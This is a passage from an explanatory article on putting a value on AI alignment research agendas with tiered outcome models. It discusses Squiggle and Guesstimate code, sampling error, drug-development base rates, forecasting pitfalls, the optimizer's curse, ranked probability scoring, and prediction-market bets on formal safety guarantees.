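| A proof in a toy setting | 0.25 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.40 |
| A component others adopt | 0.10 | 10 | 16 | 1.61 |
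| A guarantee in one domain | 0.04 | 100 | 161 | 6.46 |
| A general guarantee | 0.01 | 1,000 | 1,614 | 16.14 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | 24.61 |

The total has risen from 15.25 to about 24.6, although every probability and every median is the same.

Squiggle can't do Bayesian inference, so the user has to update the model by hand. Once other groups have adopted a component, the user mixes only the top three tiers and divides each weight by 0.15. The mean rises to about 161, compared with 100 when the values were fixed.

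### Whether the higher figure is justified

The increase comes from treating 1,000 as the median value of a general guarantee, and the estimator may have learned nothing new between the two versions. If the estimator meant 1,000 as the average over all the forms such a guarantee might take, the first model was already correct and the second overstates the total by 61%.

Squiggle can also build a lognormal from its mean and standard deviation. Entering `lognormal({mean: 1000, stdev: 1267})` keeps the same proportional spread but sets the mean at 1,000. The median is about 620, and the 90% range runs from about 124 to 3,100. Doing the same for the other tiers returns the total to 15.25.

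To choose between the versions, the estimator can ask whether half of all general guarantees would be worth less than 1,000. If so, 1,000 is the median, the higher total follows from the estimator's own beliefs, and the fixed-value model left out the best outcomes in each tier.

The size of the increase depends on the width of the ranges.

| 90% range around each median | Total |
|---|---|
| None, values fixed | 15.25 |
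| Half to double | 16.7 |
| A fifth to five times | 24.6 |
| A tenth to ten times | 40.6 |
| A twentieth to twenty times | 80.1 |

An estimator who knows less about the values will give wider ranges and so report a higher total. The higher total is justified if values ten times the median are as likely as values a tenth of it, but it is an artefact if the estimator widened the ranges out of modesty without considering whether such high values were possible.

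The shape of the distributions also matters. Normal distributions with the same 5th and 95th percentiles would give a total of about 39.7, because the top tier's median would be 2,600 instead of 1,000. They would also give about a 4% chance that a general guarantee has negative value, even though the estimator only meant to express uncertainty about how good it would be.

Wide ranges also raise the mean in Sempere's *Simple estimation examples in Squiggle* (2022), which estimates the yearly chance of a nuclear weapon hitting London. It multiplies three ranges: 0.5% to 5% for a direct confrontation between Russia and NATO, 1% to 20% for nuclear use in Europe if that happens, and 5% to 30% for London being a target. The mean is about 0.02% a year. Multiplying the three medians gives 0.009%, so more than half of the published figure comes from the width of the ranges.

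A tier also can't be worth more than removing all the remaining risk. Suppose a general guarantee that did this would be worth 2,500 units. About 17% of the draws from `200 to 5000` exceed that value. Counting each of them as 2,500 lowers the average value of the top tier from 1,614 to about 1,216, and the total from 24.6 to 20.6.

Squiggle has a function called `truncateRight` that looks suitable for imposing this limit. However, it discards samples above the limit instead of reducing them to it, so the best outcomes disappear and the top tier's average falls to about 945. Replacing the high values keeps them in the estimate:

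```
capped = SampleSet.map(general, {|x| x > 2500 ? 2500 : x})
```

### The same model in Guesstimate

In Guesstimate, the estimator enters the four ranges in separate cells, sets each to lognormal, and names them T, C, D and G for toy proof, component, domain guarantee and general guarantee. Another cell, U, holds a uniform distribution from 0 to 1. A formula then uses U to pick the tier:

```
= U < 0.60 ? 0 : U < 0.85 ? T : U < 0.95 ? C : U < 0.99 ? D : G
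```

The thresholds are running totals of the probabilities. If U is below 0.60, the programme produces nothing usable. If U is between 0.60 and 0.85, which happens 25% of the time, it produces a toy proof, and so on. Using one draw for all the tiers keeps them mutually exclusive. With a separate yes-or-no cell for each tier, some samples would count both a toy proof and a general guarantee.

It is tempting to enter a simpler formula:

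```
= 0.25 * T + 0.10 * C + 0.04 * D + 0.01 * G
```

This simpler formula gives the same mean, 24.6, but its standard deviation, about 22, measures how much the agenda's expected value would change if the estimator knew what each tier was worth. The formula with U shows what a single programme might deliver, with a standard deviation of about 265. Its most likely result is zero, with a probability of 60%, and a funder would hide this by presenting the simpler formula's histogram as the likely results of a grant.

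The ranges also overlap, so if the program draws each value independently, in about 5% of samples a guarantee in one domain is worth less than a component. This breaks the rule that each tier should be worth more than the one below, but it doesn't affect the mean. An estimator who wants to keep the order can draw one multiplier from `0.2 to 5` and apply it to 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. All the values then move together, and the standard deviation of the agenda's expected value rises from 22 to about 31.

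### Sampling error

A simulated mean changes from run to run because it depends on which samples the program draws. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. It equals the standard deviation of one sample divided by the square root of the number of samples.

| Samples | Average number that reach the top tier | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 8.4 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 3.7 |
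| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.84 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.26 |

These figures apply to any simulation that picks a tier at random for each sample, as the Guesstimate formula with U does. With 1,000 samples, one run might return a mean of 17 and the next 33, because the top tier accounts for two-thirds of the mean but only about ten samples land in it, and that count could easily be six or fourteen. Squiggle's online editor used 1,000 samples by default when QURI released the language in 2022.

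There is no need to sample the tiers, because their probabilities are already in the model. The estimator can ask for the mean of each range separately and weight the means:

```
0.25 * mean(toy) + 0.10 * mean(component)
  + 0.04 * mean(domain) + 0.01 * mean(general)
```

With 1,000 samples for each range, the standard error is about 0.7, lower than the random-tier method achieves with 100,000 samples. Squiggle's symbolic format removes this error by storing a distribution as an equation. For example, `mean(Sym.lognormal({p5: 200, p95: 5000}))` returns 1,614 without drawing any samples.

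The weighted sum is also a useful check on `mixture`. According to Squiggle's reference page, `mixture` adds probability curves, which can require converting lists of samples into smooth curves first. This conversion loses information. *More small modifications*, a documentation update, gives the example of `5 to 100000000`, whose true median is about 22,000. Squiggle gives a positive median when it stores the distribution as samples but a negative one after conversion, because the smoothing spreads some probability below zero.

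According to an early list of known bugs, added in *Merge pull request #329 from quantified-uncertainty/bugs.md*, mixtures of distributions with very different means can come out "fairly warped". Its example mixes a distribution centred on 1 with one centred on 100 billion. An outcome ladder also mixes small and large values, so the bug could affect it, though the five-tier ranges are much closer together and later versions may have fixed it.

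The same list includes a warning about the means of very wide ranges, with `5 to 50333333` as an example. The true mean of that distribution is about 2.6 billion, roughly 50 times its 95th percentile. The highest 0.1% of outcomes account for about 96% of that mean, so the mean of 1,000 samples will usually be far too low.

### Comparing two agendas

With fixed values, the five-tier agenda (15.25) ranked below its rival (16.5), which has a lower chance of a general guarantee but gets more value from partial results. Both estimates depend on what a general guarantee is worth. Whatever the true figure is, it is the same for both agendas, so the model should draw it once and use it twice:

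```
general = 200 to 5000
agendaA = 5.25 + 0.010 * general
agendaB = 9.50 + 0.007 * general
mean(agendaA - agendaB)
```

This code leaves the lower tiers at their fixed values to isolate the shared uncertainty. The five-tier agenda, A, now averages 21.4 and the rival, B, averages 20.8, so the range has reversed the ranking. A is ahead only when a general guarantee is worth more than about 1,417, which happens in 36% of samples, but its lead in those samples can be very large. If the value can't exceed 2,500, B is ahead again, by 0.6. The choice between these two agendas therefore depends on the most a general guarantee could be worth.

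If the estimator typed `200 to 5000` separately in the second and third lines, each sample would use different values for a general guarantee, such as 3,000 for A and 400 for B. The average difference would still be about 0.6 in A's favour, but the comparison would be much noisier.

| | One shared draw | Separate draws |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the difference | 6.1 | 25 |
| Standard error with 1,000 samples | 0.19 | 0.79 |
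| Share of samples in which A is ahead | 36% | 43% |

With separate draws, B would have the higher average in nearly a quarter of runs of 1,000 samples, compared with only about one run in a thousand with a shared draw.

Squiggle keeps its samples in order, so the first samples of `agendaA` and `agendaB` both use the first sample of `general`. The documentation in *More small modifications* warns that this link breaks if a distribution is converted to another format. Subtracting a set of samples from itself should give zero, but Squiggle treats a symbolic normal distribution minus itself as the difference between two independent distributions. Anyone comparing agendas should therefore avoid converting formats before subtracting.

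Other versions of Squiggle may handle a reused variable differently. *FOLK WISDOM*, a set of notes on an implementation in the programming language C, discusses a Python example in which `a` is 1 to 3, `b` is 2 × a, and `c` is b ÷ a. If the program reuses the same draw of `a`, `c` is exactly 2, as a reader would expect, but if it draws `a` afresh each time, `c` ranges from about 0.9 to 4.3. Running this three-line test before building a comparison easily shows which rule a tool follows.

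### Which inputs drive the result

The next table varies one input at a time in the version with ranges. When the chance of a general guarantee changes, the chance of "nothing usable" changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

| Input | Total at a fifth of its starting value | Total at its starting value | Total at five times its starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a general guarantee, starting at 1% | 11.7 | 24.6 | 89.2 |
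| Median value of a guarantee in one domain, starting at 100 | 19.4 | 24.6 | 50.4 |

The chance of a general guarantee matters about two and a half times as much as the chance of a domain guarantee, because the general tier contributes 16.14 to the total and the domain tier contributes 6.46. In a model that only multiplies and adds, a given percentage change in an input moves the total in proportion to that input's contribution.

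The comparison assumes the two inputs are equally uncertain. If forecasters agreed that the chance of a general guarantee was between 0.8% and 1.2%, the total would vary only between 21.4 and 27.8, and the value of a domain guarantee would become the more important uncertainty. Guesstimate's built-in sensitivity analysis reflects only the ranges the user enters.

Entering the top-tier probability as a range can raise the mean a second time. The range `0.002 to 0.05` has a median of 1% but a mean of 1.6%. With a mean value of 1,614, this raises the top tier's contribution from 16 to 26. If the forecaster's overall probability is 1%, the model should use 0.01, because expected value depends only on the average probability when the probability and the value are independent. To show uncertainty about the probability, a forecaster can use a beta distribution with a mean of 0.01, which also prevents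 probabilities above 1.

### What published models include

Published Squiggle models often keep the binary structure of success or failure and put ranges on the numbers. In a ten-minute exercise in the same 2022 post, Sempere compared several career opportunities by estimating each one's value if successful, its probability of success and the effort required. The table did not account for partial success.

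The values were relative, so only their ratios were meaningful. Sempere found such estimates much quicker to produce but more error-prone and harder to interpret or dispute. The units in the five-tier example have the same weakness. A reader can use them to rank two agendas, but can't tell whether either is worth its cost until somebody estimates the value of one unit in money or risk.

Sempere also wrote a Squiggle model of AI risk, which multiplies together the probability that power-seeking AI exists by a given year and the probability that it causes an existential catastrophe. The accompanying text sets the second probability at 95%, but the public code uses 50%. The model doesn't include research results, so using it to value an alignment agenda would require a further step linking each result to a lower probability of catastrophe.

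One file in *time-to-botec*, a project that compares sampling in different programming languages, contains code with graded outcomes. It mixes 0, 1, `1 to 3` and `2 to 10` with weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives a mean of about 0.89. The mixture has the same structure as an outcome ladder, but its purpose is to test software, and the numbers don't describe a research programme.

The Effective Altruism Forum's *Squiggle* topic page lists 34 posts from 2022 to early 2025, including models of AI risk, grantmaking careers and the cost-effectiveness of research and development. None of the titles refers to a model of an alignment agenda with explicit intermediate tiers, but a post with a more general title or an unadvertised file on Squiggle Hub could contain one.

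The five-tier model takes only a few lines of code, so coding can't be the reason such models are scarce. An estimator publishing one has to define the tiers and defend nine numbers, five of them probabilities, for research with few precedents.

### Drafts written by a language model

QURI released Squiggle AI in January 2025 to make models quicker to write. The user describes what to estimate, and a language model, originally Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes the Squiggle code. The system runs the code and sends any errors back to the language model until the program works. Optional steps then look for suspicious results and add documentation. At launch, most drafts took between 20 seconds and 3 minutes and cost 10 to 35 cents. The lead developer said his modelling time had fallen from two or three hours to between 10 and 30 minutes.

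The automatic repairs find code that won't run, but they don't reliably find code that runs and models the wrong thing, such as code that adds overlapping benefits as if they were tiers. An estimator can test a draft of the five-tier model by giving it fixed values and checking that it returns 15.25.

QURI reported that Squiggle AI tended to be overconfident, could leave out crucial considerations, and often gave very different results when run again on the same question. One draft put the social benefits of smoking for a teenager at $500 to $2,000 a year, an estimate the developers called clearly overconfident. They had no quantitative measure of output quality, partly because cost-effectiveness estimates rarely have a known right answer.

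For payoffs with long upper tails, overconfidence lowers the estimate. If a language model gave each tier a range from half to double its median when a fifth to five times the median was justified, the total would be 16.7 instead of 24.6. Leaving out possible harms would make the estimate too high.

QURI advised users to generate two to four models for each question and adjust them heavily. For an alignment agenda, the user should define the tiers first and use the same definitions in every run. Otherwise, two drafts may give different results because they cover different outcomes. Agreement between runs is weak evidence that the numbers are right, since the same language model may make the same mistake each time. Newer language models may write better code, but the 1% chance of a general guarantee would still need evidence.

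## Where the tier probabilities come from and how to check them

An estimator can get the 1% chance of a general guarantee from the record of similar research, from a chain of judgements about the steps that lead to it, or from experts who name a figure directly. Each method has its own typical errors.

### Base rates from drug development

A base rate is the share of past cases that ended in a particular way. Drug developers have good base rates because nearly every new drug goes through the same stages. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II tests for signs that the drug works, Phase III tests it on many more patients, and a regulator then decides whether to approve it.

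Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) covers 10,954 programmes from 2014 to 2023, each testing one drug for one disease. The table's last column assumes an approved drug is worth £1 billion.

| Stage | Chance of passing | Chance that a new Phase I drug gets past this stage | Expected value on entering the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% | 47.3% | £67 million |
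| Phase II | 28.0% | 13.2% | £141 million |
| Phase III | 55.0% | 7.3% | £505 million |
| Regulatory review | 91.8% | 6.7% | £918 million |

Suppose the three phases cost £10 million, £30 million and £150 million. If a company had to pay for all of them in advance, it would spend £190 million for an expected benefit of £67 million. If it can stop at the first failure, it expects to spend 10 + 0.473 × 30 + 0.132 × 150, or about £44 million, for an expected net gain of about £23 million.

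These phases are milestones rather than tiers, because a drug that passes Phase II and fails Phase III usually helps nobody. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* comes closer to an outcome ladder. It reviews acute-injury treatments that were first tested on small rodents, and classifies 83 drug therapies that went on to human trials.

| Outcome | Therapies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New drug approved for the condition tested | 3 | 3.6% |
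| Approved for it, with caveats | 4 | 4.8% |
| Approved only in some regions | 5 | 6.0% |
| Approved for a different condition | 29 | 35% |
| Failed or not approved | 42 | 51% |

The largest group of apparent partial successes is misleading because it includes statins and the antibiotic minocycline, which doctors already prescribed for other conditions. The injury research didn't lead to their approval, so the value of those approvals would belong in tier 0 of an outcome ladder.

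The probability of a rare outcome is hard to estimate even with 83 cases. The 95% confidence interval for full success runs from 1.2% to 10.1%, about an eightfold range.

Base rates also depend on the period and the method. Citeline's rates for Phases I and III were lower than in its previous analyses. Analysts usually calculate a phase's success rate by dividing the number of drugs that advanced by the number that advanced or stopped, which leaves out drugs still in trials. In *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) criticised biases in this approach and instead compared the number of drugs entering Phase I with the number approved.

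### Why alignment has no comparable record

Published drug failure rates go back to 1963. *Need for NAMs*, a review of that history, draws on 25 publications covering 60 partly overlapping periods. Alignment, by contrast, has few ambitious agendas, no standard stages and no regulator to decide which agendas worked.

Suppose researchers have tried 20 ambitious agendas and none has produced a general guarantee. If each had a 14% chance of success, all 20 would fail about 5% of the time. The record is therefore compatible with a success rate of 10%, 1% or 0.01%. Most of the 20 would also be unfinished, so counting them as failures would be premature.

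Ruby (2024) argued in *How do we know that "good research" is good?* that people can judge research by whether it works or by whether good researchers approve of it, and that only approval is available for work on aligning superintelligence. Approval is a poor source of base rates because the people who give it often work on the same agendas.

The lower tiers have better precedents. A forecaster could estimate the chance of producing a verified component from past attempts to verify compilers, kernels and network software. The list of attempts would have to come from funding records, because abandoned projects are less well known than successes such as seL4 and CompCert.

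### Chains of conditional judgements

When there are no past outcomes to count, an estimator can estimate how likely a programme that has reached one tier is to reach the next. In the five-tier example, these probabilities are 0.40, 0.375, 0.333 and 0.20, and their product is 0.01. The table shows the effect of setting all four a fifth too low or a fifth too high.

| This tier or higher | Original chain | Each judgement a fifth lower | Each judgement a fifth higher |
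|---|---|---|---|
| A proof in a toy setting | 40% | 32% | 48% |
| A component others adopt | 15% | 9.6% | 21.6% |
| A guarantee in one domain | 5% | 2.6% | 8.6% |
| A general guarantee | 1% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Expected value of the agenda | 15.25 | 7.2 | 28.9 |

A forecaster would hardly notice the difference between 0.20 and 0.16, but four such differences in the same direction cut the agenda's value by more than half. *The Health of Nations Fund* reports a similar test on a large simulated portfolio of drug projects. Lowering every phase's chance of success by a tenth cut the mean return to shareholders from 12.0% to 10.3% a year and nearly tripled the chance of default on the riskier debt, from 0.12% to 0.34%.

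Yudkowsky (2016) argued in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that multiplying the probabilities of a chain of stages tends to give too low an estimate. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to under 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, the same reasoning put his chance of winning the nomination at 25%, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

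Yudkowsky blamed three habits of forecasters. They judge a later stage by what they believe today instead of assuming that every earlier stage has gone well. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so they rate near-certain steps as doubtful.

The effect of ignoring earlier successes can be large. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a problem is easy, in which case each of four steps has an 80% chance, and a 90% chance that it is hard, in which case each has a 20% chance. The first step has a 26% chance overall, and a careless forecaster multiplies 26% by itself four times to get 0.5%. The correct figure is

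0.1 × 0.8⁴ + 0.9 × 0.2⁴ ≈ 4.2%

Passing the first step is evidence that the problem is easy, which makes the remaining steps more likely.

*Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki version of the argument, adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. Someone who never gives a stage more than an 80% chance will give any ten-stage plan at most an 11% chance.

Defenders of multiplying conditional probabilities along a chain of steps usually reply that the multiplication rule is a theorem, so any error must come from the numbers people put into it. Skilled forecasters use such chains by default, and people dispute how often neglected alternative routes matter. They could matter a good deal for an outcome ladder. For example, a team might prove a guarantee in one domain without first producing a component that others adopt, and a forecaster who treats adoption as a requirement will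 miss that route.

Breaking a question into alternatives can make the overall estimate too high, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains. Suppose an advocate lists eight components that an agenda might produce and gives each an independent 5% chance of adoption. The chance that at least one is adopted is then 34%. If the true chance for each is 1.3%, the combined chance is only 10%.

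The error is easiest to make on the lower tiers, where descriptions such as "useful insights for other researchers" fit many possible results. Moving the extra 24 percentage points from "nothing usable" to the component tier would raise the agenda's value by 2.4, to about 17.7.

A forecaster can test a chain of conditional probabilities by estimating the top tier's probability directly before multiplying the steps. If the direct estimate is 3% and the chain gives 1%, at least one of them is wrong. Looking for the step that explains the gap is more informative than averaging the two.

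### What experts say when asked directly

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022), six researchers from the effective altruism community each spent one to two hours comparing the value of 15 research documents. An app showed them two documents at a time, and they estimated how many times more valuable one was than the other.

The researchers disagreed widely. According to a discussion of the study, one researcher's values spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude, meaning that researcher valued the best document about 130,000 times as highly as the worst. Another's spanned 12.6 orders of magnitude, a ratio of about 4 trillion. The average span was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

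Individual researchers also contradicted themselves when the app posed similar comparisons in different ways. For example, someone might say that A is worth ten times as much as B and that B is worth ten times as much as C, which implies that A is worth 100 times as much as C, but also say that A is worth only 20 times as much as C.

*Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* develops a way to find the values that fit all the answers as closely as possible. In the example, the simplest version spreads the contradiction equally over the three answers on a logarithmic scale, which makes A worth 5.8 times B, B worth 5.8 times C, and A worth 34 times C. The larger the adjustments, the less reason there is to trust the expert.

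Sempere suggested that the variation reflects relatively undeveloped views about what projects are worth. The study had only six participants, all from one community, so it can't show how much alignment researchers in general would disagree. The documents already existed, so the participants didn't have to predict whether anyone would complete them.

Using experts' probabilities also requires choosing how to combine them. In a December 2024 copy of Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved*, 212 forecasters estimated the chance that researchers would solve the control problem before "weak" artificial general intelligence arrived. The median was 1% and the mean 4.5%.

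If these were estimates of the top tier's probability in the example, that tier would contribute 10 using the median and 45 using the mean. The mean is right if every forecaster is equally credible, but a few careless high answers can produce most of it.

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check, though they concern what AI can do rather than whether it is safe. *2025 in AI predictions* records a prediction that an AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, by the end of 2025. The highest score it lists is 37.2%. One wrong forecast doesn't show which way experts tend to err, and people who are good at predicting test scores may not be good at predicting proofs.

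Longer-range forecasts can't be scored yet, and their definitions vary. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* examines a Forecasting Research Institute tournament whose question about advanced AI had stricter criteria than Metaculus's question about weak general intelligence.

### The agenda that looks best

A funder who ranks agendas by estimated value will usually be disappointed by the winner, even if the estimates are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, illustrated this with three options whose true value is zero. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

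The effect grows with the number of options. The highest of ten such estimates averages 1.54, and the highest of a hundred averages 2.51. The effect shrinks when the true values are far apart, because errors are then less likely to determine which estimate is highest. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced some faulty simulation results but confirmed this pattern.

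Their remedy is to move each estimate towards a prior, which is what the funder would have believed before seeing the analysis. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, then

adjusted estimate = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)

w = (variance of true values) ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

Suppose ambitious agendas are worth 8 units on average, with a standard deviation of 4. A funder is comparing the five-tier agenda, its rival with better components, and a third agenda that offers only a 2% chance of a general guarantee. The estimate for the third is the least reliable because it depends on one small probability.

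| Agenda | Original estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Weight, w | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General guarantee or nothing | 20 | 8 | 0.2 | 10.4 |
| Rival with better components | 16.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 12.3 |
| Five-tier agenda | 15.25 | 4 | 0.5 | 11.6 |

The adjustment moves the agenda that looked best to last place. If all three estimates had been equally reliable, it would have lowered them without changing their order.

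The prior is hard to find, but a funder with many estimates can infer part of it from their spread. Suppose the estimates for different agendas have a standard deviation of 5, and independent estimates for the same agenda have a standard deviation of 4. The variance of the true values is then 25 − 16 = 9, which gives a weight of 9 ÷ 25 = 0.36 on each estimate. Statisticians call this kind of method hierarchical, and according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, another team published a similar solution a year after Smith and Winkler. This method can't detect an error that every estimator shares, such as optimism about the whole field.

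Shrinkage corrects a different problem from the one that wide ranges create in Squiggle. An estimator can describe the uncertainty about an agenda accurately and still have picked it because an error made it look better than it is.

### Scoring a ladder afterwards

Once a ladder's date has passed, anyone can compare the forecast with the tier that the programme reached. The ranked probability score does this for ordered outcomes. For tiers 1 to n, let oᵢ be 1 if the programme reached tier i or higher, and 0 if it didn't:

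RPS = [P(T ≥ 1) − o₁]² + [P(T ≥ 2) − o₂]² + … + [P(T ≥ n) − oₙ]²

A perfect forecast scores 0, and the worst possible forecast on a five-tier ladder scores 4. The original forecast has exceedance probabilities of 0.40, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.01. If the programme ends with a toy proof, it scores

0.60² + 0.15² + 0.05² + 0.01² ≈ 0.39

The next table compares it with an optimist's forecast of 0.80, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.10.

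| Tier reached | Original forecast | Optimist's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing usable | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| A proof in a toy setting | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| A component others adopt | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| A guarantee in one domain | 1.99 | 0.86 |
| A general guarantee | 2.97 | 1.66 |

This score penalizes a near miss less than a distant one, which is why it is used on a ladder. It also rewards honest forecasts. If the true exceedance probabilities are qᵢ and the forecaster reports pᵢ, the average score is the sum of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) plus the sum of (pᵢ − qᵢ)², which is lowest when each pᵢ equals qᵢ. If the original forecast is correct, it will average 0.42 and the optimist's forecast will average 0.76.

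One result can't show which of the two forecasters is more accurate, since they score almost the same on a toy proof. Results from 20 similar agendas would help check the probabilities of the lower tiers. If the forecast is that 40% of agendas reach at least a toy proof, about eight of the 20 should do so, and if only two did, that would be strong evidence that the forecast was too high.

The top tier's probability is much harder to check. Lowering it from 1% to 0.1%, and moving the difference to the domain guarantee, would cut the agenda's value from 15.25 to 7.15. But if 1% is correct, forecasting 0.1% worsens the average score by only 0.00008. Even 100 finished agendas would often fail to show which figure is right, because the chance that none produces a general guarantee is 37% if the true probability is 1% and 90% if it is 0.1%.

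### Bets on formal guarantees

Public bets can test forecasts sooner, because bettors choose an intermediate result with a deadline. The 2024 post *Provably Safe AI* proposed building a mechanical lock with a formal proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds, the sceptic about guarantees in biology, called the idea "a beautifully compact crux" and bet $10,000 against $1,000 from Ben Goldhaber, who supports the approach.

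The lock design must allow at least a thousand secure keys. Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no verified design, if the verification doesn't cover mechanical picking, or if nobody has made at least three consistent copies of the lock. If the locks exist, experts can study the design in advance and have until the end of 2027 to pick one. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail. If it is unclear whether anyone produced the locks, or if nobody makes a credible attempt, each side gives half its stake to charity.

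The two men negotiated how to count a partial result. Goldhaber objected to the requirement for three copies because he would have considered even one prototype an important experiment. Hatfield-Dodds replied that a lock someone can make only once isn't practically usable, and that a damaged part could end a picking contest early. Goldhaber accepted the requirement, so a single working prototype counts as a loss for him. They left disputes, including those over what counts as picking, to an arbiter from LessWrong.

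If we ignore the neutral outcome, Goldhaber breaks even with a 1 in 11 chance of winning, or about 9%. He later put his chance below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. The first deadline is 31 December 2026.

Other forecasts concern ARIA's gatekeeper. In Manifold's *Will a gatekeeper proof of concept be at least informally published*, people bet play money on whether anyone would publish a prototype by mid-2025. Prototypes for toy problems counted if the work referred to ARIA's programme or the ideas behind it. In April 2025 the market price implied an 88% chance of publication. Just after the market closed in July, the price was 1%, which suggests that traders knew of no qualifying prototype.

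A second market, Manifold's *Will a gatekeeper be deployed in the real world by EoY 2025?*, required use in an actual industry with customers. Its price fell from 66% in June 2025 to 15% in the last recorded copy. One trader pointed out that a very simple automated system might qualify without showing much about existential risk, and the market's creator agreed that simple uses would count.

These prices are weak evidence of what informed people believed. The prototype market had three traders when it stood at 88% and six when it closed, so one person could have set the price. The fall still shows why a forecaster should record a probability early, since a price of 1% at the deadline doesn't demonstrate foresight.

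Some prediction-market questions are easy to settle but don't measure research progress. Manifold's *Will TA2 funding be solicited in 2025?* concerned ARIA's machine-learning area. A call for proposals was enough for a "yes", although ARIA later cancelled the area. One trader noted that other teams might reach the technical goal without ARIA's money.

More ambitious questions tend to be harder to settle. Manifold's *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency*, which Yudkowsky created, requires researchers to find a useful pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. In May 2026 it had 789 traders and stood at 26%. Yudkowsky decides what would have been unfamiliar, so the price partly reflects how traders expect him to judge.

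A similar Manifold question about GPT-2 counts the model as "solved" when researchers sufficiently understand most of its computations, but as 100% solved only when they widely agree that they understand it fully. A trader who expects a result between the two has to guess which standard the judge will use. Separate questions for each tier, with a fixed list of behaviours to explain and a required accuracy, would avoid that ambiguity.
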